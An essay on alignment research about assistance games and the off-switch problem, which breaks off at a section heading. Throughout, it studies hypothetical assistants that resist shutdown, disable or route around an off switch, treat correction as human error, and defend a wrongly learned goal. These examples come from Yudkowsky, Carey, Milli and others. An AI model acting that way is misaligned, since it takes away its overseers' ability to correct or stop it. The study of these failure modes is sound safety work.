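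A designer who adds candidate goals to strengthen deference makes guessing harder much faster than learning. With n equally likely goals, a guess is worth 1/n, so with a million goals people could serve their own goal very badly and still do better than a guess. But a yes-or-no question can halve the list, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough for a million goals. If each question loses 0.01, then c is 0.2 and staying on is worth 0.8. The assistant would prefer shutdown only if each question lost more than 0.02.

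Premise 4 is hard to deny if one accepts premise 2. The assistant has a reason to leave decisions to people only if their actions depend on the true goal, and in that case their actions are evidence about that goal.

The figure of 0.6 is easier to dispute. One commenter on the argument pointed out that people who switch off an assistant will rarely carry on without one and are more likely to repair and restart it. If there is an 80% chance that they do so and reach 0.95 after some delay, and a 20% chance that they struggle on at 0.6, shutdown is worth 0.88. The assistant should then accept shutdown whenever the loss from learning exceeds 0.12. A short stop for repairs therefore looks fairly attractive, provided the assistant expects the repaired version to serve the same goal as it would.

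Scott Alexander retells the argument as a joke in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, which it guesses is blue. People rush to switch it off, arguing that it should let them because whatever they go on to make will at least be the right color. The AI resolves its uncertainty with one short question, asking what their favorite color is. They answer red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

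### Why the reason applies before the learning

The table describes the assistant's choice today, while it still gives each goal a one-in-three chance. Whichever goal is true, staying on is worth 1 − c and shutdown is worth 0.6. So if c is below 0.4, the assistant is certain that staying on is better, even though it is as uncertain as it can be about what people want.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion from the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. An agent that can predict it will later decide to prevent people from using the switch should make that decision now. He infers that a sufficiently intelligent assistant with uncertain goals will be exactly as willing to accept correction as one with a fixed goal T, where T is the goal the uncertain assistant would arrive at after seeing all the evidence it could collect.

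This holds for the switch but not in general. An agent can act on a conclusion before reaching it only when every goal it might end up with supports that conclusion. All three goals in the example support staying on, but they call for different actions after that, so the assistant will still ask before doing anything drastic to serve one of them.

People might also be better off with the assistant on under some of the possible goals and off under others. Suppose the assistant assigns probability q to people being better off without it. If they are, the best it can do by staying on is to learn this and then switch itself off, for 0.6 − c. Overall, staying on to learn is worth 1 − c − 0.4q. With c at 0.1, the assistant stays on unless q is above 75%, so it will stay on to check even if it is 70% sure people would be better off without it.

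In the off-switch game, an assistant never gains by evading a person who doesn't err, but the person's use of the switch is the only source of information in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this in their conclusion and say that with other sources, the assistant might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act.

In that game, if the assistant's belief about the act's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting for a person who never errs is worth 1.40. Disabling the switch and finding out the act's exact value some other way would also be worth 1.40, minus any value lost in finding out, so the assistant has no reason to do it. Waiting for the noisily rational person with β = 1 is worth only 1.21, so with her the assistant disables the switch whenever finding out would lose it less than 0.19. A small amount of human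 error and an easy source of evidence together lead the assistant to disable the switch, though neither would alone.

### Uncertainty that never goes away

If deference ends because the assistant learns, a designer might try to preserve it by giving the assistant uncertainty that no evidence can remove. Arbital also covers this attempt, which Yudkowsky rejects because it defeats the purpose.

- People behave differently depending on which goal is true. Then the assistant can learn by watching them, and its uncertainty isn't permanent after all.
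- People would do the same thing whichever goal is true, and that thing scores 0.6 under all of them. Then an assistant at least as capable as they are can do it too, and probably improve on it, so it gains nothing by shutting down.
- What people pursue has nothing to do with the true goal. Then they pursue the right one a third of the time, which is worth 0.2 on average, and the assistant's own guess is worth 1/3.

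The assistant averages over any remaining uncertainty, as the robot did when it couldn't reach the woman about her papers. If it ends up with 50% on goal 1, 30% on goal 2 and 20% on goal 3, it pursues goal 1, and its permanent doubt doesn't make it any more willing to give up control.

The three cases leave out one possibility. People might be able to work out what they want only when the assistant isn't around, much as some people can't decide where to live while their parents are in the room. The assistant would then learn nothing by watching them, but they would serve the true goal once it was gone, so shutdown would be worth 0.6, compared with 1/3 for guessing. Even so, the assistant would rather leave for a year and come back than leave for good.

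What keeps an assistant cautious, then, is how much it expects to learn. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* proposes measuring this directly. Let P be the assistant's probabilities now and P′ its probabilities at some later time. The expected information gain is

E[Σ P′(θ) · log₂(P′(θ) / P(θ))], summing over all the goals θ

where E averages over the evidence the assistant might see in between. An assistant that gives three goals equal probability has 1.58 bits to gain, and that is a ceiling on everything it can expect to learn about them in its lifetime. By the time it gives 98% to one goal and 1% to each of the others, 0.16 bits are left. In the discussion below the post, a participant adds that an agent following its own best plan uses up its expected gain quickly, and that the total over all time is finite.

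Like the probing car's entropy score, this measure doesn't account for how useful the information is, but the supply of information is still finite. Learning also weakens the case for deference that Wängberg and colleagues make by comparing the assistant's confidence in its own decision with its confidence in the person's, because it raises the former and usually doesn't change the latter.

The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that an AI that accepts correction because it understands it may be flawed must be built to keep that understanding as it becomes confident about almost everything else. According to the essay, it is easy to write down a toy prior under which certain abstract beliefs never update, but building one into a realistic reasoner would be an impressive achievement. One possible failure it lists is an agent that consults an imagined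 overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, and so eventually stops consulting.

### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander also sent the argument to Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and published Russell's objections and Yudkowsky's answers on Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander had written that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into a modern AI, because such systems learn by gradient descent (gradual adjustment toward whatever earns reward), which has no obvious place for uncertainty about a goal. Russell replied that this is true of deep learning at most, and that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, still chooses its moves with an old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He said engineers can get a system to pursue a clearly defined goal inside a fully specified environment, such as a board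 game, and can write a goal about the picture from a webcam, but can't give a system a goal about the objects in front of the webcam.

Russell also defended having the machine learn values. Alexander had said that this only moves the difficulty up a level, since somebody must now get the rules for inferring preferences right instead of the preferences. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where someone who writes down an algorithm and proves it correct has made progress compared with someone who guesses. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is progress toward what he calls a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it. But he objected that it is no progress toward an AI that people can stop, because if the rule is wrong, the AI learns the wrong goal and defends it, even though the rule was about people.

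#### Is it harmless to keep watching?

Russell's main objection was that the option Yudkowsky had added, staying on to gather evidence, is itself an act. In the off-switch game, the assistant should announce any act and let people decide, unless it is already certain what they will decide. If gathering evidence might block a railway line or use up something scarce, the assistant can't be certain that people will allow it, so it asks. Russell saw no problem with gathering evidence if it was guaranteed to be harmless.

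This works for people who never err. Suppose there is a 10% chance that continued watching does harm and is worth 0, and otherwise it leads to 0.9. Staying on without permission is worth 0.81. Announcing it is worth 0.87, because people will stop the assistant in the harmful cases and reach 0.6 themselves. Now let them also stop it, mistakenly, in some of the harmless cases:

| Chance that watching is harmful | The assistant asks only if people wrongly stop it less than |
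|---|---|
| 10% | 22% of the time |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0% | never (at best it is indifferent) |

The answer to Russell's question is that the better the assistant's reasons for thinking itself harmless, the smaller the human mistakes it will tolerate. Yudkowsky worries about the case where people try to switch the assistant off for a reason missing from its model, so that their decision looks to it like a mistake.

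#### Could a sensible prior leave out the truth?

Russell thought the argument assumed an absurd assistant. A Bayesian agent starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, so it should never be absolutely certain of something absolutely wrong. An assistant would insist on paperclips only if someone gave it a prior on which people want the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colors and every other wish has probability zero. Russell added that a small omission from the prior would do little harm. If the prior rules out the true goal but allows one that gives people 99.9% of the value, they will still be far better off than without the assistant.

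The 99.9% in this reply measures how good the result is for people, and a nearly correct prior can still lead to a result far from the best one. For example, if a household cares about ten things and the assistant's prior includes only nine, the assistant will put nothing into the tenth. If the benefits of the ten things simply add up, the household gets about 90% of what it could have had. But if the tenth is breathable air, the household gets no benefit from the other nine either.

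Yudkowsky answered that he expects any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state to leave the assistant, once it has stopped looking for evidence, with an average goal far from what people value. He expects that maximizing this average will destroy everything they care about. His argument doesn't require the prior to give the true goal zero probability, because the assistant would act on the average even if the true goal kept a few percent of the probability throughout. He gave no proof, and the claim is hard to test because it covers every rule people know how to write. Russell gave no example of a prior that certainly avoids the problem either.

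#### When does the assistant stop learning?

Russell described an assistant that keeps acting cautiously, asking permission and observing as long as it can still learn something. Yudkowsky replied that it stops sooner. An agent stops exploring and acts when it doesn't expect further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts, or when the evidence isn't worth gathering. It can foresee that moment and will protect itself until then.

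He is right about the stopping point, as the garage showed, but defenders of Russell's side answer that a Bayesian agent that has stopped asking can still be surprised. Suppose the assistant in the three-goal example is 98% sure of goal 1 and is pursuing it when a person lunges for the switch. The assistant thinks she would do this 1% of the time if goal 1 were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, so by Bayes' rule its confidence in goal 1 drops to 35%. Continuing is now worth 0.35, well below the 0.6 it expects from shutdown, but asking her what she wants is worth almost 1 again. The assistant therefore drops goal 1, keeps hold of the switch and goes back to asking questions.

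For any sign that people want the assistant off, one can ask why it wouldn't simply update on the sign and then trust its updated beliefs. Yudkowsky calls this the fundamental obstacle. People who reach for the switch are trying to tell the assistant that its way of forming beliefs is broken, but an ordinary Bayesian agent will treat this as more evidence and process it in that same way.

Alexander declined to judge the exchange, but he thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. He thought Yudkowsky's replies made sense if it could, and Russell's if it could not. Russell said the two sides were having trouble agreeing because MIRI's argument seemed to rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal.

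### Vendrov's defense and Christiano's answer

Ivan Vendrov, who has written in defense of uncertain objectives, reports that almost none of the alignment researchers he knows consider them a promising approach, most often because of fully updated deference. He thinks this is a poor reason. He first sets aside the case where the prior gives the truth zero probability. Any advocate of assistance games would insist on a prior that includes the truth, he argues, and such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, such as one over every possible computer program. Reasoning with it might be hopelessly slow, but that is a separate problem.

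With the truth included, Vendrov asks whether the assistant is right that shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, people who switch it off get 0.6 when they could have had almost 1, and an assistant that stops them is helping them. If it is wrong, it has made a factual mistake, and a more capable assistant will make fewer of those. On this view the problem should shrink as AI improves. Vendrov concedes that a capable system can still hold false beliefs, and he takes seriously one version of this objection, that developers may select systems for getting things done and put less weight on whether their beliefs are true. But he regards that as an objection about competition between developers, with little to do with deference.

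A reader objected that a more capable assistant corrects only what its objective defines as errors. If a designer defines what a household wants as whatever it buys, a more capable assistant will predict the household's purchases more accurately. But it will never discover that purchases were the wrong thing to predict, because under its definition they are what the household wants.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave Vendrov a similar answer. Uncertainty doesn't keep an assistant correctable once it has all the evidence, so a designer still needs a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers think nobody will find such a procedure soon. They became interested in corrigibility because it might let them do without one, by leaving people able to fix whatever the procedure they do have gets wrong. They take the fully updated argument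 to show that uncertainty can't provide this kind of corrigibility. Vendrov's first step is to set aside the case of a wrong prior, which is the failure these researchers expect.

Christiano accepts that the argument holds in the limit but is less sure how much it matters before then. He mentions a conversation in which Russell seemed to think that inferring goals may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so people would always have a prior good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short transition, or if AI does much of the cognitive science itself. He is unenthusiastic about uncertainty for a different reason. If a machine kills everyone, he thinks the cause is unlikely to be that it was unsure whether people would mind.

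Vendrov replied that his remaining disagreement was mostly over teaching. He would rather point newcomers to the arguments about wrong models of people, which attack the premises of assistance games directly, than tell them that the games violate corrigibility, a concept that doesn't fit the framework neatly. He also agreed with Christiano that an assistance game is better understood as a statement of the problem than as a solution. The fully updated argument is still valid, but its importance depends almost entirely on how likely the learned goal is to be wrong.

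### A right goal and a wrong one

If the assistant has learned the right goal, its refusal to shut down is harmless and may even protect people from their own mistakes. For this reason, a participant in the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* didn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, and described an AI with a good enough distribution over goals as "aligned but not corrigible". As an example of good enough, the participant said that a household robot needn't find the best possible cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

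The same refusal is dangerous if the assistant has learned the wrong goal. The next table takes the view of people deciding whether to build the assistant, who don't know whether its learning rule will find the right goal. An assistant with the right goal is worth 1, and people get 0.6 on their own. The last column assumes that people notice a wrong goal and switch the assistant off before it does any harm.

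| Chance the learned goal is right | Never defers, wrong goal worth 0 | Never defers, wrong goal worth −10 | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | −2.30 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.996 |

Accepting shutdown does best in every row, but by very different margins. If people also switch off a good assistant by mistake 5% of the time, the last figure in the bottom row falls to about 0.98. At that value, accepting shutdown is worse than never deferring if a wrong goal would be useless, but much better if it would be catastrophic. If a wrong goal would cause a loss of 10, an assistant that never defers is better than no assistant only if its goal has more than a 96% chance of being right.

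The assistant calculates nearly 1 in every row because it measures success by the goal it has learned. Calculating more carefully would not give it the −10.

Some wrong goals cause no conflict. Arbital lists several cases:

- the best outcome under the learned goal is also the best under the true one, though the two rank worse outcomes differently;
- the assistant has a limited task and doesn't care what people do with everything else;
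- it expects its result to be good enough for people that they won't object;
- it expects to lose more by fighting than the difference is worth.

For example, if what people would do after a shutdown scores 0.97 out of 1 by the assistant's learned goal, and resisting them would lose 0.05, the assistant lets them shut it down. Alexander was more pessimistic, and thought an assistant whose goal was 0.1% off would refuse shutdown just as one with an outrageous goal would. Which view is right depends on how much the assistant would lose by resisting, and a very capable one may lose little.

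A programming error alone can make the learned goal wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which mistakes in the reward function remove the assistant's incentive to follow a shutdown command. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still identifies the two weak points known from the off-switch game, an overconfident agent and a person who makes mistakes.

Once the assistant has learned, it would resist a correction to its prior even more strongly than it resists being switched off. Suppose the designers of the three-goal assistant realize that the true goal is a fourth one, which they left out, and they want to add it to the prior. The assistant assigns the fourth goal zero probability. By its estimate, people who shut it down would still serve one of the three goals and achieve a value of 0.6, whereas a version of itself with the new prior would learn the fourth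 goal and serve it very well, which is worth 0.

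## When the assistant learns the wrong thing

The three-goal assistant resists any attempt to add a fourth goal because its prior gives that goal zero probability. The designers made this mistake when they chose the prior, but learning makes it worse, since an assistant whose prior leaves out the true goal usually becomes more confident in a false one as evidence comes in.

### Certainty about the nearest wrong answer

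Suppose an assistant will order a woman's lunches, and it learns her tastes from a record of her own past choices. It considers it equally likely that she likes meat and picks it 80% of the time, or that she has no preference and picks it half the time. In fact she is trying to give up meat and manages to avoid it one day in three.

Each lunch with meat multiplies the odds that she likes meat, rather than doesn't mind, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Each lunch without meat multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 600 lunches, 400 of them with meat, the odds are 1.6⁴⁰⁰ × 0.4²⁰⁰, or about 115 to 1, so the assistant is 99% sure that she likes meat.

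The probabilities come from a set of lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), which also explain where belief ends up. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis f predicts observations whose true probabilities are f*:

D(f* ‖ f) = Σ f*(x) · ln(f*(x) / f(x)), summing over the possible observations x

The divergence from the truth is 0.049 for "likes meat" and 0.057 for "doesn't mind", so the odds favoring "likes meat" grow by about 0.8% per lunch on average. (The notes give 0.021 and 0.025 because they use base-10 logarithms.) Berk proved in 1966 that, with repeated independent observations, belief concentrates on the hypotheses in the prior with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger models.

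Growth of 0.8% is so slow that chance often matters more. Over 600 lunches, the number with meat typically varies by about 12 either way, and swapping one meatless lunch for one with meat multiplies the odds by 4. After those 600 lunches, there is about an 80% chance that the assistant will be at least 99% sure of one of its two hypotheses, including a 29% chance that it will be that sure of "doesn't mind". *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a starker case, in which a learner thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally bad, but after 100 tosses there is a 76% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one of them.

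The assistant has no way to notice that both of its hypotheses are wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. If the woman ate meat 100 days in a row, the probability of that record under the "likes meat" hypothesis would be about 2 in 10 billion. Yet the assistant would be surer than ever that the hypothesis was right, and would still expect her to skip meat one day in five.

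A tiny prior probability on the truth would have fixed this. If the assistant had given "trying to give it up" a one-in-a-million chance, with the correct predicted rate of two lunches in three, that explanation would have become as probable as "likes meat" after about 270 lunches on average. With a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero no matter how many lunches the assistant observes.

### Corrections the assistant misreads

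*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is moving too close to her. None of the goals the robot considers possible includes distance from people, so it treats the push as evidence about the goals it does consider. If it tracks only how high it carries a cup and how long its path is, it may conclude that she likes cups carried high. Keeping a full probability distribution over goals doesn't prevent this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that such methods use a person's actions to work out which hypothesis is correct, without considering whether any of them is.

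The assistant can also learn the wrong thing when its list of possible goals is right but its model of the person is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person departs from rationality with robots that assume she is noisily rational. Wrong assumptions did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person in a gridworld looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and never considers a larger one farther off. A robot that assumes she can see both rewards infers that the near one is almost as good.

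People also try things out to discover what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) simulates a person with four options, each of which pays off with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. In each of 50 rounds, she suggests an option, and the robot picks that one or another. She sees whether it paid off, but the robot sees only her suggestions. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total number of payoffs when it knew how she was learning, and when it assumed that she already knew the best option but sometimes suggested another by mistake.

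| How she learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payoff, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives options she is unsure about the benefit of the doubt | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-perfect learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

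The robot that assumed the person already knew the payoffs made things worse for every learner but one. The −0.71 reflects the approximate method that trained the robot, since a robot that did what she suggested would score zero. After five suggestions, the mistaken robot's estimate of the payoffs was worse than its prior for three of the five learners. Chan and colleagues also prove that a learner who always picks what has worked best so far can get stuck with a robot that picks whatever she has suggested most often. Once they settle on the same option, neither ever tries another. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the sizes of the losses are weak evidence of how large they would be in real households.

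### Obedience that falls as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such errors affect a robot that takes orders. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to do it or something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and taste. Only the person knows the weights, θ. The rounds are independent, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

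If the robot's model is right, acting on its average estimate of θ does at least as well in expectation as following every order, and it does better unless the person always orders the best act. In the limit, the robot follows an order only when the order is best. In simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned. The more erratic the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying her, though the gain took longer to appear because her orders carried less information. This is the fully updated problem with orders instead of a switch.

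Now suppose the robot's model leaves out a feature. A woman with high blood pressure can have one of three soups, and the robot knows only how cheap and how tasty they are:

| Soup | Cheapness | Taste | Salt (unknown to the robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | −1 | −1 | high |
| Lentil | 0 | 0 | none |
| Noodle | 1 | 1 | high |

Suppose a woman orders lentil soup from a robot that assumes she cares only about cheapness and taste. If her weights on the two add up to a positive number, noodle soup is best, and if they add up to a negative number, fish soup is best. No weights make lentil the single best choice, so the robot brings her noodle or fish instead, starting with her first order. If it had also considered salt, it could have made sense of her order.

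In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra features, unrelated to the person's reward, obeyed more than robots with the right model and still ended up with the full gain. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of including too many features, though nobody can list every feature a person might care about.

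Misjudging how erratic the person is can do less harm than leaving out a feature. Milli and colleagues prove that this error doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the person's orders most probable, without a prior. Assuming a noisier person only multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A robot that also uses a prior doesn't have this guarantee.

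They also propose a test for missing features. The robot simply obeys for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in the simulations. After each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to choose the same act. With the right features, the acts almost always match. If they match too rarely, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

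The lentil soup fails the test at once, but a missing feature is much harder to detect when the robot knows many others. A robot that tracks one feature can explain an order only for the act that ranks highest or lowest on that feature, so with ten acts to choose from, an order for any of the other eight would expose the problem. A robot that tracks nine features can explain an order for any of the ten acts. The geometry is like that of three points on a sheet of paper. Unless the points happen to line up, they form a triangle, and each corner is the farthest point in some direction. A robot missing just one of the ten features in the simulated world would pass the test however long the trial lasted.

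Carey found another way a robot could pass its trial. Suppose a fault in the program makes the robot record a good act and a bad act as the same act. The person orders the good one every day, and by its own records the robot predicts her orders perfectly. When the trial ends and the robot starts choosing for itself, it carries out the bad act every time, so if the good act was shutting down, it will never shut down again.

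### A plus sign for a minus

Carey's main example uses the same kind of game, but the programmers may have made a mistake in the reward function, and the robot doesn't account for that possibility. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the person knows which. In one case in ten, regardless of θ, the program has a plus sign where the minus sign should be.

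| | Safe act | Risky act, in truth | Risky act, as the faulty robot sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky act under both values of θ. It is still uncertain about θ and learns from her orders, but nothing she could tell it about θ would change that preference. The fault and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Even a person who always gives the right order gets an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05 from the whole game, so she would be better off without the robot.

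Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Suppose the person can order it to shut down, for a reward of 0, after it has started on the risky act but before the damage. A correct robot would obey. The faulty one expects a reward of 2 or 54 from continuing, so it carries on. Carey's robot assumes that the person gives a random order less than 1% of the time. Since no value of θ the faulty robot considers would make shutdown the right order, it treats the order as one of these random ones.

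Now suppose the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the robot has to stop whenever she gives the order. She asks for the safe act, and if the robot starts on the risky one she shuts it down. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the program is correct and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. (She can get 1.45 by ordering the risky act when θ is 0, so 0.9 is only what the simplest plan guarantees.)

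The example is deliberately harsh. If the sign error has probability p, the robot without a hard-coded shutdown is worth 1.5 − 25.5p to a person who gives good orders. This is negative only when p is above about 6%, and at p = 1% it is about 1.25. But a robot with the error ignores the button, however rare the error is.

The hard-coded shutdown stops working once the robot can do the risky act without passing through the point where she can stop it. A faulty robot expects her to press the button only by mistake. Such mistakes are rare, but the robot still takes a detour to avoid them if the detour loses it nothing, and the result is −2.5 again. Carey then tries to fix this with rewards. If the programmers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, the correct robots shut themselves down too, and the person gets nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by carrying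 on, the robot lets her stop it when the detour would lose it a little, but takes the detour when that would gain it a little, for example because it has found another use for the button's parts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems assume the robot has the correct posterior, so they don't cover a robot that has learned the wrong thing. Carey objects that too much has to be right before a person can rely on the off switch, including the prior, the reward function and the way the program tells one act from another. People want an off switch mainly for cases where one of these is wrong.

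### Small changes to the off-switch game

The discussion post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* keeps the assistant's program the same but changes the rules of the game. The original proof assumes that the game lasts one round, that the person judges perfectly, and that asking her has no downside.

Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible acts, the second of which is equally likely to gain or lose 1 point per round. The assistant proposes the first act, and she tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that the first act has negative value. But staying on to propose the second act is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 points over the remaining 99 rounds, while shutting down is worth 0. So the assistant ignores the order and waits for the next round.

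The post fixes this by letting her answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". If she had thought the second act was any good, she would have said "wait". The assistant can therefore infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing useful left to propose, so it has no reason to stay on.

Longer games also make the assistant's proposals harder for her to judge, because a plan may run for many rounds and branch on her later answers. She will sometimes reject a good plan, and an assistant that knows this will give her refusals less weight. The assistant could propose one small step at a time, which she can judge more reliably, but then it has to ask her about every mug and cushion it touches. Like the garage assistant, it will skip the questions that aren't worth the interruption, so it will sometimes act without giving her a chance to stop it.

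According to the post, the way these assistants fail is somewhat reassuring. They mostly pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the act the person has just rejected. The post suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how much of it is enough.

A commenter replied that the assistant can cope with a person's mistakes if it knows what kind she makes, and that the serious problem arises when its model of her is wrong. The post's main author agreed that this was a severe problem. In a separate comment, the post's adviser gave the example of an assistant so sure that someone loves vanilla ice cream that, when she asks for chocolate, it concludes she is embarrassed about her plain tastes.

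Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a person prefers vanilla. If it sensibly assumes that people ask for chocolate 95% of the time when they prefer it and 5% of the time when they don't, two requests are enough to make chocolate the more likely preference. If it thinks embarrassed vanilla lovers ask for chocolate half the time and real chocolate lovers 60% of the time, the person has to ask 26 times. If it thinks both ask equally often, no number of requests will change its belief.

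### If there is no single goal to learn

So far we have assumed that the person has a true θ, even when the assistant can't find it. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that people have one. He had spent the day writing and rewriting an article, and asked whether his "revealed preference" was to write and delete articles while frowning at the keyboard. People also want things without wanting the consequences, and favor something under one name while opposing it under another. Whoever programs the assistant has to decide which of these preferences count.

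Spizzirri (2026) makes a more systematic case in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no right answer even in principle. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. If Berlin is right, no utility function can fully represent what people value, but assistance games assume that one does.

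The lunch example suggests what a Bayesian assistant would do in that case. Suppose that, nine times in ten, a woman would choose visiting her mother over meeting a work deadline, the deadline over her son's football match, and the match over visiting her mother. No set of values for the three produces this pattern. If the assistant assumes that she is noisily rational, the best fit gives all three the same value, because each is chosen as often as it is rejected. The assistant becomes more and more certain that she doesn't care which she does. It will then pick whichever is easiest to arrange, and any penalty for bothering her is enough to stop it from asking.

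A designer could let the assistant keep several utility functions and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri replies that the assistant still has to act, so it must weight the functions, which brings back the common measure, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person each time, which Spizzirri says can't scale. But defenders of assistance games hoped the assistant would ask, and Benavoli and colleagues expected unranked options to make it defer more often. Whether asking is practical depends on how many of a person's daily choices involve real conflicts between the functions. For most people the share is probably small, and those are the choices they would least want to hand over.

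Spizzirri also argues that the meaning of values changes as the assistant operates. Someone who has trusted an assistant for years may approve things she would once have refused. An assistant told to get her consent will count that approval as consent, though she may not be able to say whether it really is. This objection doesn't depend on Berlin, and it applies to any assistant that treats θ as fixed. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for a bounded tool that people monitor, and sees the danger in autonomous systems that outgrow their specification.

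### Is a slightly wrong goal good enough?

One general reply from defenders is that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, as the post's adviser said of Carey's examples, while granting that some methods are more fragile than others. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the sign error as a special defect of assistance games. A robot with the fixed goal 2 + 52θ would do the same damage, and would never have learned from orders. But the methods still differ. The hard-coded shutdown copes with a wrong reward function as long as one small part works and the robot can't get around it, while the uncertain assistant's willingness to stop depends on the reward function that has gone wrong.

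The other reply, which Russell gave Yudkowsky, is that a goal 0.1% off would still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Some of the models support this. In Milli and colleagues' simulated world, a robot that knows θ exactly except that it ignores one of ten equally important features gets about 95% of the best possible reward on average, because the acts it prefers are no worse than average on the ignored feature. If it ignores five, it gets about 71%.

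That result depends on the robot choosing among ten random acts, but a more capable assistant can look for extreme ones. Suppose a woman's assistant buys fertilizer for her farm. Each bag adds 1 point to the harvest, and x bags together do 0.00005x² points of damage to the local wells. She has never used more than 20 bags, and at 20 bags the damage is 0.1% of the benefit, too little to show up in her choices. The assistant learns that each bag is worth 1 point and buys as many as it can.

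| Bags the assistant can get | Value by the learned goal | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | −40,000 |

On her own, she would get 19.98. The assistant with the slightly wrong goal does better than that up to 19,980 bags, and 250 times better at 10,000, so Russell's reply holds over a very wide range. Beyond that range, the same small error is ruinous. If the assistant's prior includes no goals that involve wells, it can only treat her complaint about the water as a mistake. A designer can check the goal only against her choices in situations she has already faced.

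Errors can also grow at an earlier stage, when the assistant infers the goal from her behavior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can greatly distort the inferred reward. The paper proves this for acts that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed acts and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and for whom those acts are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact acts the assistant observed.

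Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, and prove a second result for better-behaved people. Roughly, if making an outcome more valuable to someone never makes her less likely to choose it, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between her real behavior and the model, where c measures how sharply her choices respond to her reward. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.04. In their simulations, and in a test with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, even though it seems natural.

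The second result is good news for researchers who want to improve models of people, but it limits only the error in the reward parameters, not the loss from acting on them. Hong and colleagues say that they could not limit that loss without knowing where the assistant will act, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. The farm is such an environment once the assistant can buy 20,000 bags.

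## Proposals for keeping deference after the assistant has learned

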